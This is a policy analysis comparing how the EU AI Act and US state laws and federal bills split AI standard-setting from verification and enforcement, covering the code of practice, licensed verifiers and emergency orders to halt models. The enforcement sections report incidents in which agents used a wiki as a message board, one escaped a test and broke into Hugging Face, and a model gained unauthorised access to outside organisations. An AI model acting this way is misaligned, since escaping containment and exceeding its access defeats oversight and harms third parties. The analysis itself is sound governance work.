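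The Commission interprets this narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when cited, so drafts, agendas and minutes can stay private. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter sent in April, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public may see minutes or lists of participants. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry near the end of the process, but someone who objects to a clause on human oversight can't find out which companies asked for it or what the committee said about the alternatives.

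### Late standards and a later law

The Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to a working paper of the Council of the EU. In 2025 it replaced the request and extended the deadline to August 2026, when most high-risk rules were due to apply. The paper projected delivery in the second half of 2026, so companies would have had almost no time to use the standards before the rules applied.

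In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed that if the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they can skip the final vote and publish immediately. CEN and CENELEC (2025) described this as exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version, so a consumer group could point out a flaw and still see the standard published unchanged. The Commission would then have to decide whether the flaw was serious enough to refuse citation.

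The first major standard written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, was ready in July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*). The standard on risk management is still in development, according to a list from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, reached its public enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule, and is due for publication in January 2027. Their *prEN 18229-1*, on keeping logs, reached the same stage 15 months late and is expected to be published in May 2027. The Commission still has to review each standard after that.

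The Commission could have filled the gap with common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, although it might issue guidance. By then it had proposed postponing the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

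| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The law firm Cooley calls the missing standards the main reason for the first delay. Many governments were also late in setting up their enforcers. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single contact point (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

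The Commission originally wanted the rules to start soon after it confirmed that standards or other support was available, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the member states wisely chose fixed dates instead. Under the Commission's version, companies on the committee could have postponed their own obligations by drafting the standards slowly.

Still, the EU responded to late standards by delaying the law. This spared companies from guessing what compliance meant, but job applicants will wait another 16 months for protection. Temporary common specifications for the simplest duties, such as keeping logs, would have let at least those start on time.

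### Do companies' own documents become the standard?

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies are already filling the gap in standards. For example, if a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud and no standard specifies an acceptable rate of false accusations, the agency or its supplier has to choose a rate and write down why. If the software later accuses innocent people, courts and regulators will consult that document because they have little else, and its contents will gradually determine what the law means.

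The article's strongest examples come from outside the AI Act. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud after using a risk-scoring algorithm, and there was no published error limit that would have required it to stop. American employers that use AI in hiring still work under federal guidelines written in 1978 for paper tests, and must decide for themselves how to apply them to software. Both examples show that a missing or outdated standard can cause trouble, but in neither does a court adopt a company's document as the legal test. No court could yet have done so under the Act's high-risk rules, which don't apply until December 2027.

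The Act also gives companies' own documents less legal weight than the argument suggests. Only a cited standard or a common specification creates a presumption of compliance, so an authority may reject a supplier's chosen error rate. But the authority needs experts and a better benchmark to do so with confidence. Since most companies will assess their own systems, a small national authority may well accept any document that looks plausible.

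The article's prediction about weak enforcement is therefore reasonable, but the article doesn't show that companies have already replaced the standard-setters. A good test would be to compare the error rates companies adopt now with those the finished standards allow. If the standards copy common practice, as API's offshore standards often did, the prediction will have been right.

### Thirteen experts and a code of practice

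Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must document the model and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce severe risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. CEN and CENELEC are not writing standards for these duties, because the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. Developers can rely on the code of practice instead.

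The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Almost 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. Work began on 30 September 2024. After three drafts, the experts published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The Commission and a board of member states judged it adequate on 1 August.

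The code changed considerably during drafting. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, but the third moved it to a list of further risks that developers should consider. The final code requires every developer of such a model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten, partly because the experts merged some of them.

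Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model developers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. The AI Office held separate workshops for developers, while most other participants sent written comments or joined large online meetings. The drafters needed information from developers about their models, so some separate meetings were reasonable. The published drafts also let outsiders see each change and object before the text was final, which they could not easily do with JTC 21's working documents.

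The code is only partly a technical standard. It sets precise deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, but it is much less precise about the pass mark for the biological-weapons test. Under the code, each developer writes its own safety framework, defines levels of risk in measurable terms and decides which levels are acceptable. Much of the standard for this part of the work therefore comes from the developer's own document. The AI Office can object, but two developers could choose different limits and both follow the code.

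The code also requires independent outside evaluators for most models with systemic risk. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. Use of the second exception could easily become common while few qualified evaluators exist. The AI Office could limit this by publishing a list of evaluators it considers qualified.

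### What does signing the code do?

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its legal duties, though signing doesn't create the formal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. Non-signatories have the same duties but must prove compliance in their own way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the Act, not for breaking a promise in the code, but it must take such promises into account when it sets a fine.

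The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had more than two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

The Commission had a stronger position here than with the high-risk standards because it could have imposed common rules if the code had not been ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had found it inadequate. Companies that disliked the draft therefore couldn't rely on delay to avoid rules, whereas power companies could when NERC abandoned its winter standard.

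### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not delay, began on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

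*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. Developers can be fined for giving a false or misleading answer or for refusing access to a model. The Commission usually tries to negotiate before ordering a developer to change or withdraw a model, and it can make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

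Incidents at American developers soon put pressure on the office to do more. OpenAI admitted on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the Commission confirmed two days later that it had received an incident report. It would not say when the report had arrived, although the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 11 September a spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict or even recall models "in extreme cases".

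In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about other incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and it had the power to demand more.

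Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both incidents began during tests. But it also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the Act doesn't cover internal testing, the AI Office could do little about a dangerous model at that stage, however good the code is.

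Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, that month or in January (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model yet. That is not surprising after four months of enforcement, especially since the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). As a result, nobody has tested whether the code is precise enough to prove a violation in court.

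### How do the two routes compare?

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Experts sent to JTC 21, mostly by national standards bodies | 13 independent experts appointed by the AI Office |
| Time to first major text | About 38 months | About nine months |
| Main enforcers | National authorities | The AI Office |
| Enforcement starts | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2026 |

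The code took about a quarter of the time, even though the table compares a complete code with just one of the standards that high-risk systems need. Part of the difference comes from the subject. JTC 21 must write rules that work for thousands of companies selling hiring software, medical devices and exam-marking tools. The code applies to far fewer developers and leaves many of the hardest choices to them. Trying to set a single pass mark for biological risk would probably have made the drafting take much longer.

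Companies can influence both routes. They can send staff to draft JTC 21's standards, and outsiders will struggle to find out who those staff are. Companies had no seat among the code's 13 authors, but they had special access to them. Large developers also had some bargaining power even after the consultation closed, because they could credibly threaten not to sign the code, as Meta's refusal shows.

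The code's main advantage for enforcement is that the AI Office followed its drafting from the start and can use what it learns from cases when it encourages revisions. The main danger is that the office helped produce the code, so it may be slow to admit that part of it doesn't work. A national authority has less reason to defend a weak standard for high-risk AI systems. If it finds one, its government can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

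The Omnibus has made the two routes less distinct. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and finance. If OpenAI sold hiring software based on one of its models, JTC 21 would write the standards for the software and the AI Office would enforce the law. A national authority that suspected a violation could ask the office to act, and the office would have four months to agree or give its reasons for refusing.

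## How do American AI laws and bills divide the two jobs?

The European Union regulates frontier AI through a single law, while the United States has laws in three states, no federal law, and several competing plans for one. Most of these American laws and plans start from a safety framework that the developer writes. They differ on who can declare a framework inadequate, who checks whether the developer follows it, and who can act if a model is dangerous anyway.

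### Three state laws with little standard-setting

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives enforcement to the state attorney general but leaves most standard-setting to the developers. The law lists the subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and incident response, and the developer decides what to promise on each. No state official has to approve the framework, and no outsider has to check that the company follows it. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its promises.

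New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern, except that a new office inside the state's financial regulator has some power to make rules for developers. The attorney general brings the cases, so the two jobs are separate, but the office will really be setting standards only if its rules go beyond paperwork.

Illinois's SB 315 adds verification by requiring large developers to undergo independent audits, but the state does not license the auditors, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Illinois and New York also require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, compared with 15 days and $1 million in California. The Illinois governor had not signed the bill when FPF wrote in June. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*,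 a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, later counted three states with such laws.

Under this approach, a developer could promise to run the biological-weapons test on novices, choose a very lenient pass mark, and release a model that gives a great deal of dangerous help. An honest auditor in Illinois could confirm that the developer had kept its promise. New York's new office might be able to demand a better test, but the other two states would probably have to change their laws to do so.

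### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A developer's duties grow with its size.

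| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough |

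All three tiers cover only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise this threshold but not lower it. Ruling out a lower threshold is a mistake, because better methods may soon let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. ARI would let the regulator adjust its threshold for this reason.

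The under secretary would also be the main public standard-setter, and would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. These could be strict, for example requiring every developer to test its models on novices and hold back any model that doubles the novices' success rate. But they could also do little more than repeat the bill's list of subjects, which closely resembles California's.

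The penalties for a weak framework are unclear too. The bill punishes violations of its section on transparency, which lists what a framework must contain but doesn't mention the under secretary's requirements. A developer could argue that it can't be fined just for falling short of those requirements. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence requiring frameworks to meet the regulations.

### Verifiers that write their own tests

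An organisation that wants to become an IVO must send the under secretary a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it will use to judge developers, how it will update those benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrections, and who will do the work. The under secretary can license the organisation only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the organisation is independent of the AI industry. The IVO must assess its client at least every six months, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

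The bill gives IVOs only a general idea of what counts as safe enough. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year but might help someone start an epidemic that costs $5 trillion. Two competent IVOs could easily put the chance of this at 0.5% and 2% a year. The first would calculate an expected annual harm of $25 billion and pass the model, while the second would calculate $100 billion and fail it.

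This definition can also excuse a developer from taking cheap precautions. If a safeguard costing $10 million would cut the chance of the epidemic from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would prevent $20 billion of expected harm a year. But the developer wouldn't have to add it, because the model already passes without it. A better rule would also require any safeguard whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

The bill does seem to settle one technical question. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. An IVO should therefore compare a model with a search engine, as Gupta and colleagues did, and not with a rival model, as Reflection did. The IVO would still choose the tasks, participants and pass mark, unless the under secretary's rules specified them. The organisations that verify compliance would thus probably write much of the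 detail of the standards.

### Where the idea came from

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a similar system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve the outcome.
3. Each company must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules.
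4. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcome.

This approach is attractive because it gives governments expertise they lack, and because private regulators could change their tests much faster than Congress changes a law. It works best if the government can see the outcomes. A licensing agency could compare accident rates for delivery robots, but AI-assisted epidemics are too rare to compare. For those, the agency would have to judge the IVOs by the quality of their methods, which requires the same expertise the government lacks.

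Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that joined a licensed private body and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. That protection would give developers a reason to join, but it would leave some victims without compensation. The FRONTIER Act instead makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the verifiers.

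Some states have also considered the idea. An early version of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed IVOs, but the version that became law only orders a study, according to FPF.

### Can the government keep the verifiers strict?

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose their own IVO. Suppose the government licenses four, each has an independent 30% chance of being lax, and developers can tell which ones are lax. The chance that at least one is lax is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, so a developer that wants an easy assessment can usually get one. If the government assigned IVOs at random, the developer's chance of getting a lax one would be 30%.

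The under secretary would have a strong reserve power to prevent this, at least on paper, and could reject an IVO's plan, set minimum requirements for all assessments, or order an extra assessment at any time. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if it missed serious problems in a model it had verified. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent.

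But the under secretary needs staff who can find the flaws in a plan, and the bill provides no dedicated money for them. The only fees it creates would fund a register of developers. It also doesn't specify how many experts the new office would have or what it could pay them.

The threat of lawsuits would not make IVOs much more careful either. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Negligence would not be enough, although it was for the Paris court that ruled against TÜV Rheinland over PIP's breast implants. Some protection is reasonable, because few organisations would audit frontier models if one missed flaw could make them liable for an epidemic. A cap on damages would protect IVOs while still giving them a reason to be careful.

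### Who could sue, and who could stop a model?

The FRONTIER Act separates standard-setting from enforcement. The under secretary would write rules but could not fine anyone. The US attorney general would sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. State attorneys general who opt in could bring the same cases under the federal law, so there could be as many as 51 enforcers.

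Letting IVOs refer violations directly to both federal and state attorneys general helps with the problem of a lax enforcer. If a president wanted to protect a favoured developer, a state such as California or New York could still bring a case. But the US attorney general could stop the state's case by filing one over the same violations, and it would stay blocked even if the federal case ended in a cheap but binding settlement. Congress could let a judge lift the block when a settlement is clearly inadequate.

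The Secretary of Commerce would be responsible for stopping dangerous models, and could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

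The secretary must consult the under secretary but may ignore the advice. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has already published relevant methods, which gives the department a reason not to publish any. Requiring a written technical opinion for every final order would make more sense, given the confused decision in June to impose export controls on Anthropic's models.

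To prevent another improvised decision, the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could probably avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as competition with China.

The bill would also bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting. This would probably displace most of the three state laws, although lawyers could argue about whether an obligation that predates the bill is "new". States could still regulate how businesses use AI and protect children from it. Developers would gain a single set of rules, but states could not impose stronger ones if the under secretary's were weak.

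### The other federal designs

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the July bill as a stand-alone version of part of the draft. The draft relied on CAISI's director instead of a new under secretary. A single IVO would have checked both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. The draft applied this requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and had no section on emergency orders. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to FPF, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets no end date.

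Senate Majority Leader John Thune has worked on a different approach with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers a general duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They disagreed about who should run the tests.

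A general duty doesn't go out of date the way a written test does. But it gives developers very little guidance in advance, and judges without scientific training might end up deciding how much uplift is reasonable. A general duty would work better alongside a technical standard.

OpenAI's June plan gives CAISI much of the technical work but no power to stop a release. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Politico published the confidential text in October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that would override state laws, because the wording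 was "not precise enough".

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has personally proposed going further, with a regulator modeled on the FAA that would both set standards and enforce them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added compulsory risk assessments, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

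David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His suspicion is understandable, since the head of a leading developer was proposing rules for its own industry. But the plan would mostly burden the largest developers, and a waiting period would set back the developer in the lead more than its rivals. The plan's details, especially whether small companies had to pay for the same tests, would matter more than who proposed it.

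### ARI keeps the final word with government

ARI would have a public regulator write the minimum standards, using evidence from developers, CAISI and independent researchers. Companies could contribute but would not write the text. The standards would cover five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
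- loss of control

Each new version would have to protect the public at least as well as the last. This would stop a regulator from quietly weakening a standard under pressure, although the regulator could still replace a technical requirement with a better one.

ARI also separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. IVOs could eventually do much of the compliance checking, but government would always judge the frameworks itself. The move to private checking would happen in three phases.

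1. Government does all the checking.
2. Each developer faces both a government examination and one by an IVO of its choice.
3. Each developer chooses one IVO and the government assigns another, while government examiners still do some of the work.

With the same four IVOs as before, the chance that the developer's chosen IVO and the assigned one are both lax is about 15%, compared with 76% if the developer's choice alone is enough. (After the developer takes a lax IVO, if there is one, an average of 0.44 lax ones remain among the other three, and 0.44 ÷ 3 is about 15%.) The government would also investigate if the two IVOs disagreed. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and no IVO could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer.

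In September a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged the Senate to adopt similar principles. Its letter asked for government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards and for independent audits to be mandatory (ARI, 2026).

ARI's plan has the clearest answer to private capture, but it depends heavily on the government's own capacity. The regulator would have to test every covered developer from the first day, which CAISI could not do with its present staff. ARI therefore asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers. The plan would also let Congress choose between one agency and several, so it does not settle whether standard-setting and enforcement belong together.

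The table compares these designs with the state laws. It leaves out Gadinis's private board and the industry-run bodies that Hassabis and the Treasury favour. "Unclear" means that the answer can't be determined from the public accounts.

| Design | Writes the standards | Verifies | Enforces | Can block a release | Reserve power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Nobody has to | State attorney general | Nobody | None |
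| New York, RAISE Act | Developer, with rules from a state office | Nobody has to | State attorney general | Nobody | State office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Outside auditor | State attorney general | Nobody | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, with Commerce Department rules | Licensed IVO | US and state attorneys general | No emergency power | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary (minimums), developer (framework), IVO (tests) | Auditor and licensed IVO | US and participating state attorneys general | Commerce Secretary | Under secretary |
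| Thune's proposal | Congress, as a general duty | Disputed | Partly the Commerce Secretary | Government, subject to court challenge | Unclear |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI, with developers | CAISI | Unclear | Nobody, on the basis of an evaluation | Unclear |
| Anthropic's bill | Unclear | Unlicensed evaluators | Unclear | A court, at the government's request | Unclear |
| Amodei's proposals | Public regulator | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The same regulator | Government | The regulator writes the standards itself |
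| ARI's blueprint | Public regulator | Government, later with IVOs | Government | Government, with a court's approval after 72 hours | The regulator writes the standards itself |

### When a model passes the test but is still dangerous

Suppose a very large developer runs the biological-weapons test correctly and its model passes. Two months after release, an auditor finds that several copies of the model working together give far more help with such weapons than one copy does. The test covered only one copy, so the developer hasn't broken the written standard.

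Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would have seven days to report its finding to the under secretary and the developer. The developer would then have seven days to say what it planned to do, and the IVO another seven to say whether the plan was enough. The under secretary might wait four weeks for the complete file, and the model could stay on sale during that time.

The developer could also refuse to change anything. The bill would penalise it for failing to respond or for lying, but doesn't clearly penalise it for rejecting the IVO's advice. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but lists them among the rules on licensing IVOs, so they might not bind developers. If the IVO thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model immediately.

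The IVO could add the new scenario to its own tests, but nothing would require it to tell the other IVOs. A rival developer with the same problem might keep passing another IVO's tests. The under secretary would see the report and could immediately order an extra assessment of the rival, but changing the minimum requirements for everyone would take a public consultation.

Under ARI's plan, an examiner who saw an imminent danger that the standards didn't cover would have to report it immediately. The government could halt the model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, and until there was a final order, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. ARI's version protects better against a politically motivated order, and three days should be enough to prepare a request if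 the government has competent staff.

The difference would be greater if the danger were serious but not imminent. ARI says that further development or deployment should stop while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate. The finding would also inform the next version of the standards, so every developer would eventually have to test several copies together. An examiner's mistake would sometimes stop a safe model, so the regulator would need to decide disputes quickly.

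Thune's proposed duty of care would continue after the model passed the test. The Commerce Secretary could ask what the developer had done since the auditor's warning, and a developer that had ignored it would struggle to show it had taken reasonable steps. The government could then block the model and defend its decision in court. But the reported terms don't guarantee an independent auditor to find the problem.

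### What has become law?

By early December 2026, only the three state designs in the table had become law. The FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to have passed either chamber. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft.

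For a few days, Thune's proposal seemed close to being introduced. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Thune said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", but that Trump saw no need for Congress to act. By 15 September, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described consensus as elusive. No text appears to have become public since.

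Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for a federal law on 7 October. They include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The plans from OpenAI, Amodei and ARI are still proposals, as is the bill Anthropic is revising.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.
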